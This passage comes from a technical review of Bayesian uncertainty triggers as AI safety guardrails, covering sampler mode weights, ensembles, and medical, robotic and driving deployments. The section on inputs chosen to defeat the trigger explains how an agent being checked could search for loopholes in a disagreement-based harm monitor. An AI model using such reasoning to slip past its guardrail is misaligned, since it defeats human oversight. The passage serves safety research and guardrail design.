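Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among arms with unknown average rewards. Each of the ten arms had a known list of ten features, each 0 or 1. A hidden list of the same form determined which features counted toward the reward, and an arm's average reward was the number of those features it had. Each reward also included random noise with a variance of 1.

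If a reward exceeded a limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The limit was roughly the average reward expected from the best arm. The agent favoured arms with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicted with its safety. An episode also ended after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejected all ten arms.

The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several rejection thresholds. One used the average predicted harm, one the highest harm in the plausible set, and one the simpler rule for independent data. The fourth used the true probability of harm, which a real system would not have.

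At low thresholds, the average-harm guardrail prevented all deaths and the cheating guardrail prevented nearly all. At higher thresholds, the agent often died under the average-harm guardrail and generally earned less than under the cheating one. With a threshold of 0.1, even the cheating guardrail had a high death rate, because small risks accumulate. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying.

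When α was close to 1, the plausible-set guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so both deaths and rewards were low. At intermediate values, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than the average-harm guardrail. The simpler rule, which assumes independent data, was about as cautious as the plausible set with a low α, even though the data here were not independent.

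The guarantee applies only at the most cautious end of this range. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists, all with the same prior probability, so a 5% failure risk requires α below 0.00005. Above about 0.001, the theorem gives no guarantee. In a separate test without a guardrail, the highest prediction in the plausible set still exceeded the true harm probability far more often than the theorem required. But the good overall record came from less dangerous actions, and for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

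The experiment can't show how sampling errors affect the guardrails. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (Bengio, 2024), a summary of the paper, describes the tests as toy settings in which the Bayesian calculations can be exact. Every hypothesis therefore had its correct posterior probability, and none was missing.

### Missing, spurious and misweighted modes

In his February 2024 essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Yoshua Bengio considers missing modes the serious danger because they can lead to confidently wrong predictions about harm. Spurious modes, hypotheses that seem plausible but are wrong, worry him much less. They may predict harm where there is none and block a safe action, but the system would still consider the correct hypothesis. He also expects some training methods to make spurious modes unlikely, since one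 can draw hypotheses from the model and check them against data.

His third category is slightly inaccurate probabilities for the right hypotheses, which he thinks further training could correct. This is the closest match to a misweighted mode, but a slowly mixing sampler can get a mode's weight wrong by a factor of a thousand, which can be as bad for a trigger as missing the mode.

The argument that spurious modes mostly cause excess caution fits the worst-case trigger better than the average-harm trigger. A spurious mode can also make a system less cautious by taking probability from a correct one. Suppose the sampler in the three-hypothesis example also reports a spurious fourth hypothesis with half of the total probability, under which the action has only a 0.01 probability of harm. The third hypothesis's share then falls from 0.05 to 0.025 and the average harm falls to 0.032, so the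 action passes the average-harm trigger. The worst-case trigger still blocks the action with α = 0.005, but with α = 0.04 the third hypothesis is no longer in the plausible set.

Bengio proposes replacing repeated sampling with amortised inference, which trains a neural network to estimate the required posterior probabilities. Most of the computation then happens during training, and each later query is fast. He accepts that MCMC could work in principle, but he expects a trained network to be more efficient because it can generalise from some hypotheses to others. More computation should also bring the network's estimates closer to the true posterior without more data.

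A trained network can also miss modes, and its samples won't reveal them because it almost never generates hypotheses from those modes. An MCMC chain that never leaves its starting mode has the same problem.

Bengio suggests searching with a second, more exploratory generator. He would also have the system consider the theories people have already written down, so that it misses only hypotheses that humans miss too. That could work for scientific theories, but nobody has a comparable list of the functions an image classifier might have learned.

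### The cost of false alarms

A trigger can also be too cautious. If harm is 20 times as bad as blocking an action, blocking is the better choice whenever the average harm exceeds 1/20, the threshold in the example. With correct mode weights, the average-harm trigger therefore minimises the expected loss. A wrong decision near the threshold adds little to that loss. If blocking an action counts as a loss of 1, allowing one with an average harm of 0.0545 has an expected loss of 1.09, while allowing one with an average harm of 0.277 has an expected loss of 5.5.

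The worst-case trigger lacks this balance and is more exposed to overcounting. Suppose the third hypothesis has a true probability of only 0.1%. The average harm is then 0.011, and both harm triggers should allow the action. The average-harm trigger blocks it by mistake only if the sampler overcounts the third hypothesis by a factor of about 45. With α = 0.005, a fivefold overcount is enough to make the worst-case trigger block it. The chains in Yao and colleagues' example overcounted a mode by far more than either factor.

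Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, give a formula for choosing a threshold when a robot either acts on its own or defers to a fallback:

cost = C_err × error rate when acting × share acted on + C_def × share deferred

Here C_err is the cost of an error and C_def the cost of deferring. In their test on recognising activities in first-person video, the error rate was 36.5% when the system always acted and 19.9% when it acted only on the 10% of cases in which it was most confident. By this formula, deferring the other 90% costs less than always acting only if C_err is more than about 2.6 times C_def.

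Gaus and colleagues also found that the threshold mattered far more than the method of estimating uncertainty. When they matched the number of deferrals, seven uncertainty scores gave almost the same decisions. The scores came from a single network's output probabilities, random dropout or three separately trained networks. This suggests that modest differences between uncertainty estimates often don't change what a system does on familiar kinds of input. The result is less reassuring for novel inputs, since detecting activities absent from the training data remained close to chance.

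A robotics experiment shows how overcaution can cancel out a trigger's benefit. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. A safety filter overrode actions that would lead to a known failure or to a situation where an ensemble of networks disagreed too much about what would happen next.

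| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Epistemic uncertainty only | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Cruder measure that also picks up noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The robot had slightly fewer failures with the cruder measure, but it left so many tasks unfinished that it succeeded less often than with no filter.

In medical screening, false alarms take up the time of the specialists who are supposed to catch the errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) tested classifiers that decide from a photograph of the retina whether a patient needs a referral for diabetic eye disease. To catch all 844 positive cases in the larger of two datasets, an ordinary classifier needed a threshold so low that it also flagged 928 of the 1,034 negative cases, while a Bayesian version flagged 979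 of them.

### Uncertainty triggers in practice

The recent systems in medicine, robotics and driving described here act on epistemic uncertainty, but none uses tempered MCMC. They mostly use dropout or ensembles, which require less computation.

In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) used Monte Carlo dropout on chest X-rays. The method repeats a prediction with randomly chosen units of the network switched off each time, then measures how much the results vary. Their classifier looked for eight findings and made 30 such predictions per image. An AI agent then either committed to a diagnosis or escalated the case, for example to a radiologist.

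The agent made little use of the uncertainty when it received raw numbers. With a yes-or-no warning based on the same information, it committed to wrong diagnoses on 2.7% of the findings where the classifier was more uncertain than usual, down from 8.5%, and escalated 84% of these findings, up from 66%. Much of this benefit came from the form of the warning, since a warning based on the prediction alone also helped. Adding the uncertainty raised the probability of ranking a wrong prediction as riskier than a correct one only from 0.74 to 0.77. All 30 predictions came from variants of one trained network, so they may not show that a different mode would disagree.

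In *SAFE-CHEM*, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble of 15 networks to control a robot arm that handles vials in a chemistry laboratory. Each network started from different random weights and trained on a random quarter of the 4,000 demonstrations. The arm follows the average of the networks' proposed actions. If the variance of these proposals stays unusually high in more than two of the seven action components, a rule-based controller takes over. Jones and colleagues set the variance threshold using successful runs, and report more successes and fewer critical safety violations than with a single network.

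Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) also used an ensemble for driving in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, but without an on-off trigger. They trained each network on a different part of the experience data and gave it a fixed random component, which helps keep the networks from becoming identical. Their system tightens a collision-avoidance constraint gradually as uncertainty rises. This avoids a sudden change of behaviour at a hand-picked threshold, which they consider a weakness of earlier systems. Undercounting a mode would still leave the constraint too loose. They tested the system only in simulation, at intersections without traffic lights.

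Other driving systems use related signals. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) decides when a learning agent should ask for expert advice by measuring disagreement between several output heads that share one encoder. *SAFe-Copilot* (2025) calls on a human driver when the trajectories proposed by a single planner vary too much. This variation can be low even if another planner that fits the training data equally well would propose different ones.

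High disagreement can also be hard to interpret. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined the 100 highest uncertainty values from a simulated driving benchmark. Of these, 83 occurred during interactions with other road users, where a warning makes sense. The other 17 had no visible cause, and a safety rule that braked on high uncertainty could have stopped the car in those cases too.

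Ensembles can miscount modes too, because a mode's share of the networks depends on how often training ends there. If training reaches a mode 5% of the time, an ensemble of 15 networks has a 46% chance of missing it. Ensemble members also often converge to similar functions, as Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) note in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*. In their simulated robot tasks, a score based on a situation's distance from the training demonstrations worked about as well as disagreement between two networks for deciding when to call a stronger controller.

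Tempered samplers for neural networks are mainly research methods. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025), for instance, scales up sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of networks through a series of tempered distributions. It doesn't connect this sampler to a safety response. The risk specific to tempered MCMC therefore mostly concerns future systems, but current ensembles can already miss or miscount modes.

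Another of Mardhani's tests shows that a trigger that works on familiar data may not work elsewhere. The classifier used an approximate Gaussian process, which is meant to make uncertainty grow with distance from the training data. On its training dataset, deferring the most uncertain 20% of cases to a person left no missed positive cases among the rest. On the second dataset, without retraining, the classifier missed 616 of the 844 positive cases. Deferring the most uncertain 20% caught 97 of those 616, while deferring the same number at random would have caught about 123. Mode weights need not be the cause, since this method doesn't sample separate modes.

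### Inputs chosen to defeat the trigger

Random errors become more dangerous when an adversary searches for them. A disagreement trigger stays off when the sampled networks agree, so an adversary can look for inputs on which they wrongly agree. The adversary can also be the agent that the guardrail is supposed to check. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

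Even undirected search can find a rare loophole. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one in 1,000 harmful actions. It would nearly always block a single harmful action. But if an agent can propose 1,000 different ones and the errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. An agent that learns from the guardrail's responses could need far fewer attempts.

Missing modes make this search easier. In the three-hypothesis example, if the sampler misses the third hypothesis, every action that is harmful only under that hypothesis looks safe. Drawing more samples from the same slowly mixing chain would probably not fix this.

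A worst-case trigger is also harder for an adversary to evade than an average-harm trigger, as long as the plausible set contains hypotheses that make different predictions. The adversary can evade an average-harm trigger with an action that the modes with the largest reported weights predict is safe, even if a mode with a small weight predicts harm. Evading a worst-case trigger requires an action that every hypothesis in the plausible set predicts is safe.

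## What do experiments on deep networks show?

Sampling often improves a deep network's predictions, but stopping a sampler early can badly distort its uncertainty estimates for novel inputs. The main experiments measured accuracy, agreement between chains and the detection of novel inputs, so they don't show whether tempered samplers weight the modes correctly.

### A reference run on 512 processors

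In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to sample the posteriors of modern networks as accurately as possible, however much compute it took. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the energy surface. The algorithm gives the particle a random push and uses the gradient of the energy to simulate its path in many small steps. It then accepts or rejects the end point with a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. Every step used the full training set, which avoided minibatch noise.

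"What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?" mainly tested a 20-layer image classifier, trained on 40,960 photographs from CIFAR-10. Each new sample took 70,248 steps, and each step required a pass through all the photographs. It ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples from each and kept the next 240. This took about 61 million passes through the data, roughly 120,000 times as many as it used to train one network in the ordinary way. The work ran on 512 of Google's TPU processors, and a single sample took about an hour. The result was intended as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

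The chains sampled the untempered posterior (β = 1). Their predictions were more accurate than those of an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks (89.6% against 88.5%), so good predictions did not require a cold posterior. Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. In a test with a sampler that needs less computation, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation but lowered it from 86.9% to 85.2% without it.

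### How well the chains agreed

Izmailov and colleagues checked mixing with a statistic called R̂, which compares the variance of a quantity across all chains with its average variance within a single chain. A value near 1 means that the chains give similar results. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test data and 98% of those on test data from a set of film reviews. It was also low for most individual weights but very high for some, so the chains were in different parts of weight space.

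This is good evidence that slow mixing in weight space can be harmless. An HMC chain is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated modes, yet the samples within each chain gave diverse predictions. Izmailov and colleagues infer that the posterior has large connected regions containing networks that behave differently. For the same total computation, two or three chains gave only slightly better predictions than one.

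They also tested a small regression network with a single input variable, trained on points from three separate intervals. In this simple case, two chains gave almost identical predictions, including for novel inputs in the gaps between the intervals, where both gave high uncertainty.

Chains can have an R̂ below 1.1 and still have moderate errors in the mode weights. Suppose two modes have equal weights, and one gives an image a probability of 0.05 while the other gives it 0.95, as with the cow on the beach. Three long chains can then pass the test even if the share of samples in one mode varies between chains with a standard deviation of about 0.13. An error of this size would not stop the trigger from firing in that example, but it could change the outcome if the score were close to the threshold.

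The R̂ values for the image classifier came from ordinary test images. Izmailov and colleagues also compared predictions on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with blur, noise and other corruptions. The table shows how closely several methods matched HMC on both sets. Agreement is the share of images that get the same label, and the difference in probabilities is the total variation distance, averaged over images. The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two combined.

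| Method compared with HMC | Agreement, ordinary images | Agreement, corrupted images | Difference, ordinary images | Difference, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another HMC chain | 94.0% | 86.0% | 0.074 | 0.133 |
| Cyclical MCMC with momentum | 92.7% | 80.9% | 0.099 | 0.194 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 79.3% | 0.115 | 0.220 |
| One trained network | 85.5% | 72.0% | 0.190 | 0.334 |

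The HMC chains disagreed nearly twice as much on the corrupted images. Part of this increase would occur even with perfect mixing, because predictions on corrupted images are less certain and each chain has only 240 samples. But the increase still shows that good agreement on familiar inputs doesn't guarantee good agreement on other inputs.

Cyclical MCMC, the low-compute form of tempering that Zhang and colleagues introduced, came closest to HMC on both sets. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the mode weights are correct. A sampler could match HMC's averaged predictions without weighting each mode correctly, and the HMC chains may themselves weight the modes incorrectly.

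A closer match to HMC did not mean better predictions on corrupted images. HMC classified 70.9% of them correctly, the ensemble 77.0% and a minibatch Langevin sampler 78.8%. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that the true posterior itself generalises poorly to such images, in which case better sampling would not help.

HMC was only slightly better than the ensemble at detecting novel inputs, and it needed about 2,400 times as many passes through the data. The comparison used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. HMC reached 0.857 on photographs from other classes and 0.881 on pictures of house numbers, while the ensemble reached 0.853 on both. A specialised method that measures distance from the training data reached 0.882 on the photographs and 0.991 on the house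 numbers.

These detection scores used the probability of the predicted class, which mixes noise in the data with epistemic uncertainty, so they don't show how a trigger based on disagreement would have performed.

### What happens when the sampler stops early

In *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*, Liang, Lukens and colleagues (2025) tested samplers that ran for about as long as ordinary training. They used 1,200 handwritten digits from 0 to 7 and a small convolutional network with 6,320 weights. The novel inputs were images of the digits 8 and 9, random noise, and familiar digits with heavy noise added. They measured epistemic entropy, another name for mutual information.

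One of the two main samplers was sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of networks from the prior to the posterior through a series of tempered distributions. At each stage, it copies networks that fit the data well, drops those that fit poorly, and then moves each remaining network with a few MCMC steps. The other ran separate HMC chains in parallel, each starting from a random draw from the prior. Each short run made 160 to 180 passes through the data.

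Both samplers also had an "anchored" version, which replaces the usual zero-centred prior with one centred on a network found by ordinary training and with a tenth of the variance. This gives the sampler less space to explore and good predictions from the start, but it also changes the posterior, so even perfect sampling would not recover the original mode weights.

The table gives the average epistemic entropy in nats.

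| Method | Networks | Accuracy | Familiar digits, correct | Familiar digits, wrong | Novel inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long HMC reference run | many | 93.6% | 0.097 | 0.410 | 0.713 |
| Ensemble | 10 | 92.4% | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| Ensemble | 80 | 92.5% | 0.011 | 0.060 | 0.133 |
| Short sequential Monte Carlo | 10 | 79.7% | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| Short parallel HMC | 10 | 78.4% | 0.303 | 0.325 | 0.598 |
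| Anchored sequential Monte Carlo | 10 | 92.2% | 0.026 | 0.129 | 0.202 |
| Anchored sequential Monte Carlo | 80 | 93.3% | 0.059 | 0.273 | 0.378 |
| Anchored parallel HMC | 10 | 93.0% | 0.056 | 0.265 | 0.459 |
| Anchored parallel HMC | 80 | 93.1% | 0.070 | 0.299 | 0.531 |

The short tempered run gave about a sixteenth of the reference's uncertainty on novel inputs. The parallel HMC chains came much closer, with 0.598 nats, but their scores were also high on familiar digits. They disagreed three times as much as the reference on digits they classified correctly, and only slightly more on those they got wrong. Their accuracy was 78%, so they had probably not reached the networks that fit the data well, and much of their disagreement may have been left over from their random starting points.

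The ensemble was about as accurate as the reference, but its networks disagreed far less. On images of the digit 9, its epistemic entropy averaged 0.035 nats, about a tenth of the reference's 0.366. The ensemble's average was higher on familiar digits that it misclassified. Increasing the ensemble from 10 to 80 networks hardly changed the scores.

A low score can still work as a trigger if the user lowers the threshold. The ensemble's average score was 12 times as high on novel inputs as on correctly classified familiar digits, compared with 7 times for the reference and 2 times for the short HMC chains. The danger is greatest when a user takes a threshold from one sampler and applies it to another. For all four kinds of novel input, the reference's average score would be above the 0.3-nat threshold from the cow example, and the ensemble's would be below it.

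### How reliable is the reference?

The paper's text gives the reference run as 200,000 passes through the data, but the results table gives it as 20,000. The appendix supports 20,000, since it lists the 93.6% accuracy under that number of passes. Runs of 200,000 and 1.8 million passes reached 94.8% and 95.1%, so the 20,000-pass run had probably not converged.

The appendix also shows how uncertain the value of 0.713 is. The average epistemic entropy on the four kinds of novel input was about 0.90 in one of the longer runs, and about 0.60 and 0.44 in two other sets of results also labelled 20,000 passes. The averages for the ensemble and the short tempered run are far below all of these values. But the comparison can't show whether the short HMC chains overestimated or underestimated uncertainty on novel inputs.

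### Why the gap may not come from mode weights

The digit experiment shows the effect of stopping the sampler early, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the mode weights. A sampler that stops early can miss modes, but it can also fail to explore the mode it is in or never reach a good one.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that a large gap can occur even when the posterior has only one mode. For CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues kept most of a pre-trained network fixed and sampled only a final linear layer with 20,490 weights. With a Gaussian prior, the layer's energy curves upwards everywhere, so the posterior has a single mode. On photographs from unfamiliar classes, an ensemble of these layers had an average epistemic entropy of 0.049 nats, while the anchored HMC chains had 0.231, even though the HMC prior was much narrower. Training moved all the ensemble members towards the same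 best solution, so their predictions differed little.

The tempered sampler had a different problem. On the same photographs, a single anchored run of sequential Monte Carlo with ten networks gave an entropy of 0.0025 nats, while eight runs combined gave 0.203. This is probably because each run had copied a few networks repeatedly and the copies hadn't had time to move apart. A disagreement trigger based on one such run would almost never fire, even though there was no second mode to miss.

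Running more short chains doesn't always solve the problem. In a test on all ten digits, Liang and colleagues raised the number of networks from 32 to 128 by combining four short tempered runs instead of using one. Accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.0%, but a single longer run with 32 networks reached 85.5%. They conclude that each run needs a minimum length, no matter how many runs are done in parallel.

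One of the tests did have known mode weights. Its target was a mixture of two Gaussians, with 20% and 80% of the probability. Sequential Monte Carlo estimated the mean correctly if it made enough moves at each temperature, while HMC did not converge. Tempering clearly succeeded here, but the two modes had the same width, which is the case where tempering works best.

### Abstaining on uncertain inputs

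Liang and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty could serve as a trigger for abstaining. They trained a second, small network to predict from six measures of uncertainty, including the epistemic entropy, whether the classifier would be wrong. They counted every novel input as an error. The test set contained 2,000 familiar digits and 2,000 novel inputs.

The results below are for the anchored samplers, so they don't show how well samples from the original posterior would work. The system follows a fixed rule and abstains if the second network gives at least a 50% probability of an error. Recall is the share of wrong or novel inputs on which it abstained.

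| Method | Networks | AUROC | Recall with the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 1 | 0.828 | 16% |
| Ensemble | 10 | 0.855 | 21% |
| Anchored sequential Monte Carlo | 10 | 0.824 | 22% |
| Anchored sequential Monte Carlo | 80 | 0.884 | 39% |
| Anchored parallel HMC | 10 | 0.885 | 43% |
| Anchored parallel HMC | 80 | 0.892 | 47% |

With the fixed rule, the best sampler caught more than twice as many wrong or novel inputs as the ensemble. But most of this advantage disappeared when Liang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each method to balance missed errors against false alarms, with recall at 90% for the ensemble and 91% for the best sampler. Gaus and colleagues similarly found in tests on video that the threshold mattered more than the method of estimating uncertainty.

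The higher recall came with many unnecessary abstentions. The reported precision and accuracy imply that the ensemble would have abstained on about 38% of the familiar digits it classified correctly, and the best sampler on about 35%. The second network had also trained on the same four kinds of novel input used in the test. Results could be worse in a real system, which may meet inputs unlike any its designers thought of.

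### Parallel tempering on image classifiers

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied parallel tempering to larger networks in *Non-reversible Parallel Tempering for Deep Posterior Approximation*. They aimed to speed up round trips, in which a state moves from the coldest chain to the hottest and back.

If an algorithm picks the pairs of neighbouring chains at random, a state moves randomly up and down the chains, and the time for a round trip grows with the square of the number of chains. A common alternative is to switch back and forth between two sets of pairs: chains 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, then chains 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. A state then travels steadily in one direction as long as its swaps succeed, but a rejected swap turns it around, and most swaps are rejected with minibatches and few chains.

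Deng and colleagues therefore keep trying the same set of pairs for a window of W iterations and allow each pair at most one swap in that time. If P is the number of chains and r is the probability that a single attempt fails, the expected time for a round trip is

E[T] = 2WP × [1 + (P − 1) × r^W / (1 − r^W)]

The formula assumes that all pairs have the same rejection rate and that swap attempts are independent. A longer window makes a swap more likely before the state turns around, but it also takes more time. The best length is approximately

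W = (ln P + ln ln P) / (−ln r)

The image experiments used 10 chains and aimed for a swap rate of 0.5%. With these settings, the formula gives a window of 626 iterations and a round trip of about 17,600 iterations, compared with 35,800 without a window. The measured improvement was nearly the predicted factor of 2.

The new scheme also improved predictions on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. With a 20-layer network, accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 76.6% for ten networks trained without swaps and 76.3% for cyclical MCMC. With a 56-layer network, the accuracies were 82.0%, 81.5% and 81.8%, respectively. The likelihood of the test labels improved at both network sizes.

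Deng and colleagues did not check the mode weights of these networks, and the algorithm has no step that would make them correct. Its chains use ordinary minibatch training with different learning rates, and a higher rate acts like a higher temperature. The exact swap rule requires the actual temperatures, which are unknown, so the algorithm instead swaps two chains whenever the hotter chain's estimated energy is lower than the colder chain's by more than a buffer C. It adjusts C to reach the desired swap rate.

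For any one energy difference, some value of C gives the right swap probability on average, but a single value can't be right for all differences. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this and bound the resulting error. If each step of the approximate algorithm differs from the exact one by at most Δ, and an exact step leaves at most a fraction ρ of the distance to the target, then

distance between the two long-run distributions ≤ Δ / (1 − ρ)

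Slow mixing makes this bound useless. If Δ is 0.001 and each step removes only a millionth of the remaining distance, the bound is 1,000, but total variation distance never exceeds 1.

The algorithm was also tested on a known distribution, a two-dimensional surface with 25 modes. With 16 chains, a target swap rate of 40% matched the distribution best, while 20% gave too little probability to the modes in the corners and 60% gave a crude approximation. The swap rate therefore affects how much probability each mode receives, and the best rate could be identified only because the true distribution was known. The image classifiers could not be checked this way because their true distribution was unknown.

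The 25 modes also had nearly the same width, judging from the formula for the surface, and differed mainly in height. The surface therefore lacked the unequal widths that make tempering fail, as did the mixture that Liang and colleagues used.

More round trips don't show that the mode weights are right either, since every chain can stay in the same wide mode. Deng and colleagues estimate that their CIFAR-100 experiment would ideally use thousands of chains, but they had the compute for only 10. Zhou's theorem requires a similarly large number of temperatures, in the thousands, for a network with a million weights.

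### The case that sampling is now practical

Sommer and Rügamer argue that newer algorithms and software have made sampling competitive with methods that need less computation. They say that once training has given each chain a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as that training did, whereas it used to take 10 to 100 times as long. On a small regression task, an ensemble needed 35 networks and a longer running time to match the predictions of a single chain.

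They support their case with results from several studies:

| Network | Weights sampled | Measure | Other method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, photographs | 11.2 million | Log predictive density (higher is better) | −0.30 (ensemble) | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer, photographs | 22 million | Log predictive density (higher is better) | −0.99 (ensemble) | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, photographs | 73 million | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.56 (averaged weights) | 0.31 |
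| Llama 3, a language model | 218 million of 8 billion | AUROC for novel inputs (higher is better) | 0.80 (ordinary training) | 0.95 |

These results are strong evidence that sampling can improve predictions in networks with tens of millions of parameters. They are weaker evidence about mode weights, because samples from one or a few modes can also improve predictions.

The Llama 3 result is the most relevant to safety triggers, and the improvement is large. But the experiment compared sampling with ordinary training, not with an ensemble, so it doesn't show how much of the gain required sampling. The sampled model was also slightly worse at predicting English text, with a loss of 4.40 against 4.20.

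Sommer and Rügamer recommend running many parallel chains, each starting from a separately trained network. They consider a single long chain inefficient in high dimensions because its successive samples are too similar. Izmailov and colleagues, by contrast, found little benefit from using two or three chains instead of one with the same total computation. They compared only a few chains, on ordinary test data, which leaves open whether dozens of chains would add useful disagreement on novel inputs.

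Parallel chains are a sensible way to find more modes, but they don't weight those modes correctly if each chain stays in the mode where training put it. Sommer and Rügamer themselves note that sampling paths in high dimensions stay local.

For similar reasons, they don't consider it essential to correct errors from finite step sizes with an accept-or-reject step. When the step size is small, they expect these errors to be smaller than those from poor starting points and too few samples. Skipping the step is reasonable for predictions, but it gives up one of the guarantees that would make the mode weights correct in a very long run. They name sufficient exploration of the posterior as one of two core problems for future research and accept that convergence can't be guaranteed with realistic computation.

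### The missing ground truth

Nobody knows the true mode weights of a deep network, so researchers can only compare samplers with one another. A long HMC run is the best reference available, but if it misses a mode, a faster sampler that misses the same mode will appear accurate. Izmailov and colleagues warn that regions their method can't find could, in theory, contain most of the posterior probability. They found no evidence of poor mixing when they compared predictions across chains, but the predictions would also agree if every chain missed the same region.

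Artificial distributions have known mode weights, but they leave out much of what makes neural networks difficult. The test by Wang and colleagues is the most informative for tempering because it used modes of unequal width. But it was one-dimensional, and the error could be very different in a network with millions of parameters.

Fisher and Marzouk's small networks are a possible middle ground, because each candidate on their finite list has a known posterior probability. Researchers could use a similar network to test whether a sampler's errors are large enough to switch off a trigger. This would be an imperfect test of tempering, because moving between items on a list is different from crossing a barrier in a continuous space.

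## Would a perfectly sampled posterior give a reliable alarm?

Even a perfectly sampled posterior gives a reliable alarm only if its prior and likelihood suit the novel inputs the system will meet. Better sampling reduces the sampling error, the gap between the uncertainty estimated from the samples and the uncertainty of the exact posterior. It does not reduce the model error, the gap between the exact posterior's uncertainty and the uncertainty the evidence justifies.

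The prior matters most on the inputs where a trigger is needed. When two modes fit the training data equally well, as with the networks that recognise cows by background and those that recognise them by shape, the likelihood doesn't favour either, so their weights depend only on how much prior probability each region had. Suppose the usual bell-curve prior favours the background networks by 99 to 1. With exact sampling, the trigger stays off for the cow on the beach, while a faulty sampler that gave both modes equal weight would set it off. A more accurate sampler can therefore make an alarm worse, although nobody can count on errors in the prior and the sampler cancelling like this.

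### Weights that the training data never test

In the HMC reference run, careful sampling classified corrupted photographs less accurately than an ensemble did. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, trace this kind of failure to weights that the training data leave undetermined. (Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the correct answer for each input stays the same.)

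Their simplest example uses handwritten digits, where many pixels near the edge are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. A neuron in the first layer computes

output = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_m x_m + b)

where the x's are the pixel values, b is a constant called the bias and φ is the activation function. If pixel k is always zero in training, the product w_k x_k is zero whatever the weight w_k is, so the likelihood doesn't depend on w_k. If the prior also treats w_k as independent of the other weights, Bayes' rule gives

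p(w_k | D) = p(w_k)

An exact sampler therefore draws w_k from the prior for each network, no matter how many training images there are. Ordinary training with the usual penalty on large weights instead pushes w_k to zero, where the prior peaks.

The difference matters only when the pixel is nonzero. Suppose a corrupted image sets 100 of these pixels to 1, and the prior on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.2. Together they add a random amount to the neuron's input, with a standard deviation of 0.2 × √100 = 2. Let the rest of the image contribute −1, and let φ be the ReLU function. In the ordinarily trained network, the neuron still outputs 0. In the sampled networks, its output is positive 31% of the time and averages 0.40. The random contributions don't cancel across the samples, because ReLU replaces negative inputs with zero. The same thing happens to other neurons in the layer,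 so the later layers receive inputs unlike any they had in training.

This also happens when two pixels always have the same brightness in training. The data then determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. Izmailov and colleagues prove the result for any fixed linear relation among the inputs of a fully connected layer. For a convolutional layer, the relation has to hold within the small patches of the image that its filters process.

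They checked the mechanism by adding noise to digits along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The noise harmed the Bayesian network but hardly affected an ordinarily trained one. The two networks were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation.

The loss of accuracy can be large. A 20-layer network sampled with HMC classified 44% of the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 69% for a single trained network, although the HMC network was more than five percentage points better on ordinary photographs. On digits altered to look foggy or brighter, a small Bayesian convolutional network with one choice of prior did no better than guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90%. Ensembles avoid the problem because ordinary training brings the weights that the data don't determine close to zero in every member.

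Correct mode weights would not help, because a network weight attached to a pixel that is always zero in the training data has the same prior distribution in every mode. But the main experiments measured accuracy, and a loss of accuracy doesn't mean the alarm fails. The undetermined weights differ between sampled networks, so the predictions should scatter, and a disagreement trigger may well fire. Firing would be right for an image that the averaged networks can't classify, but the trigger would also hand over many images that an ordinary network gets right.

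### Low uncertainty far from the data

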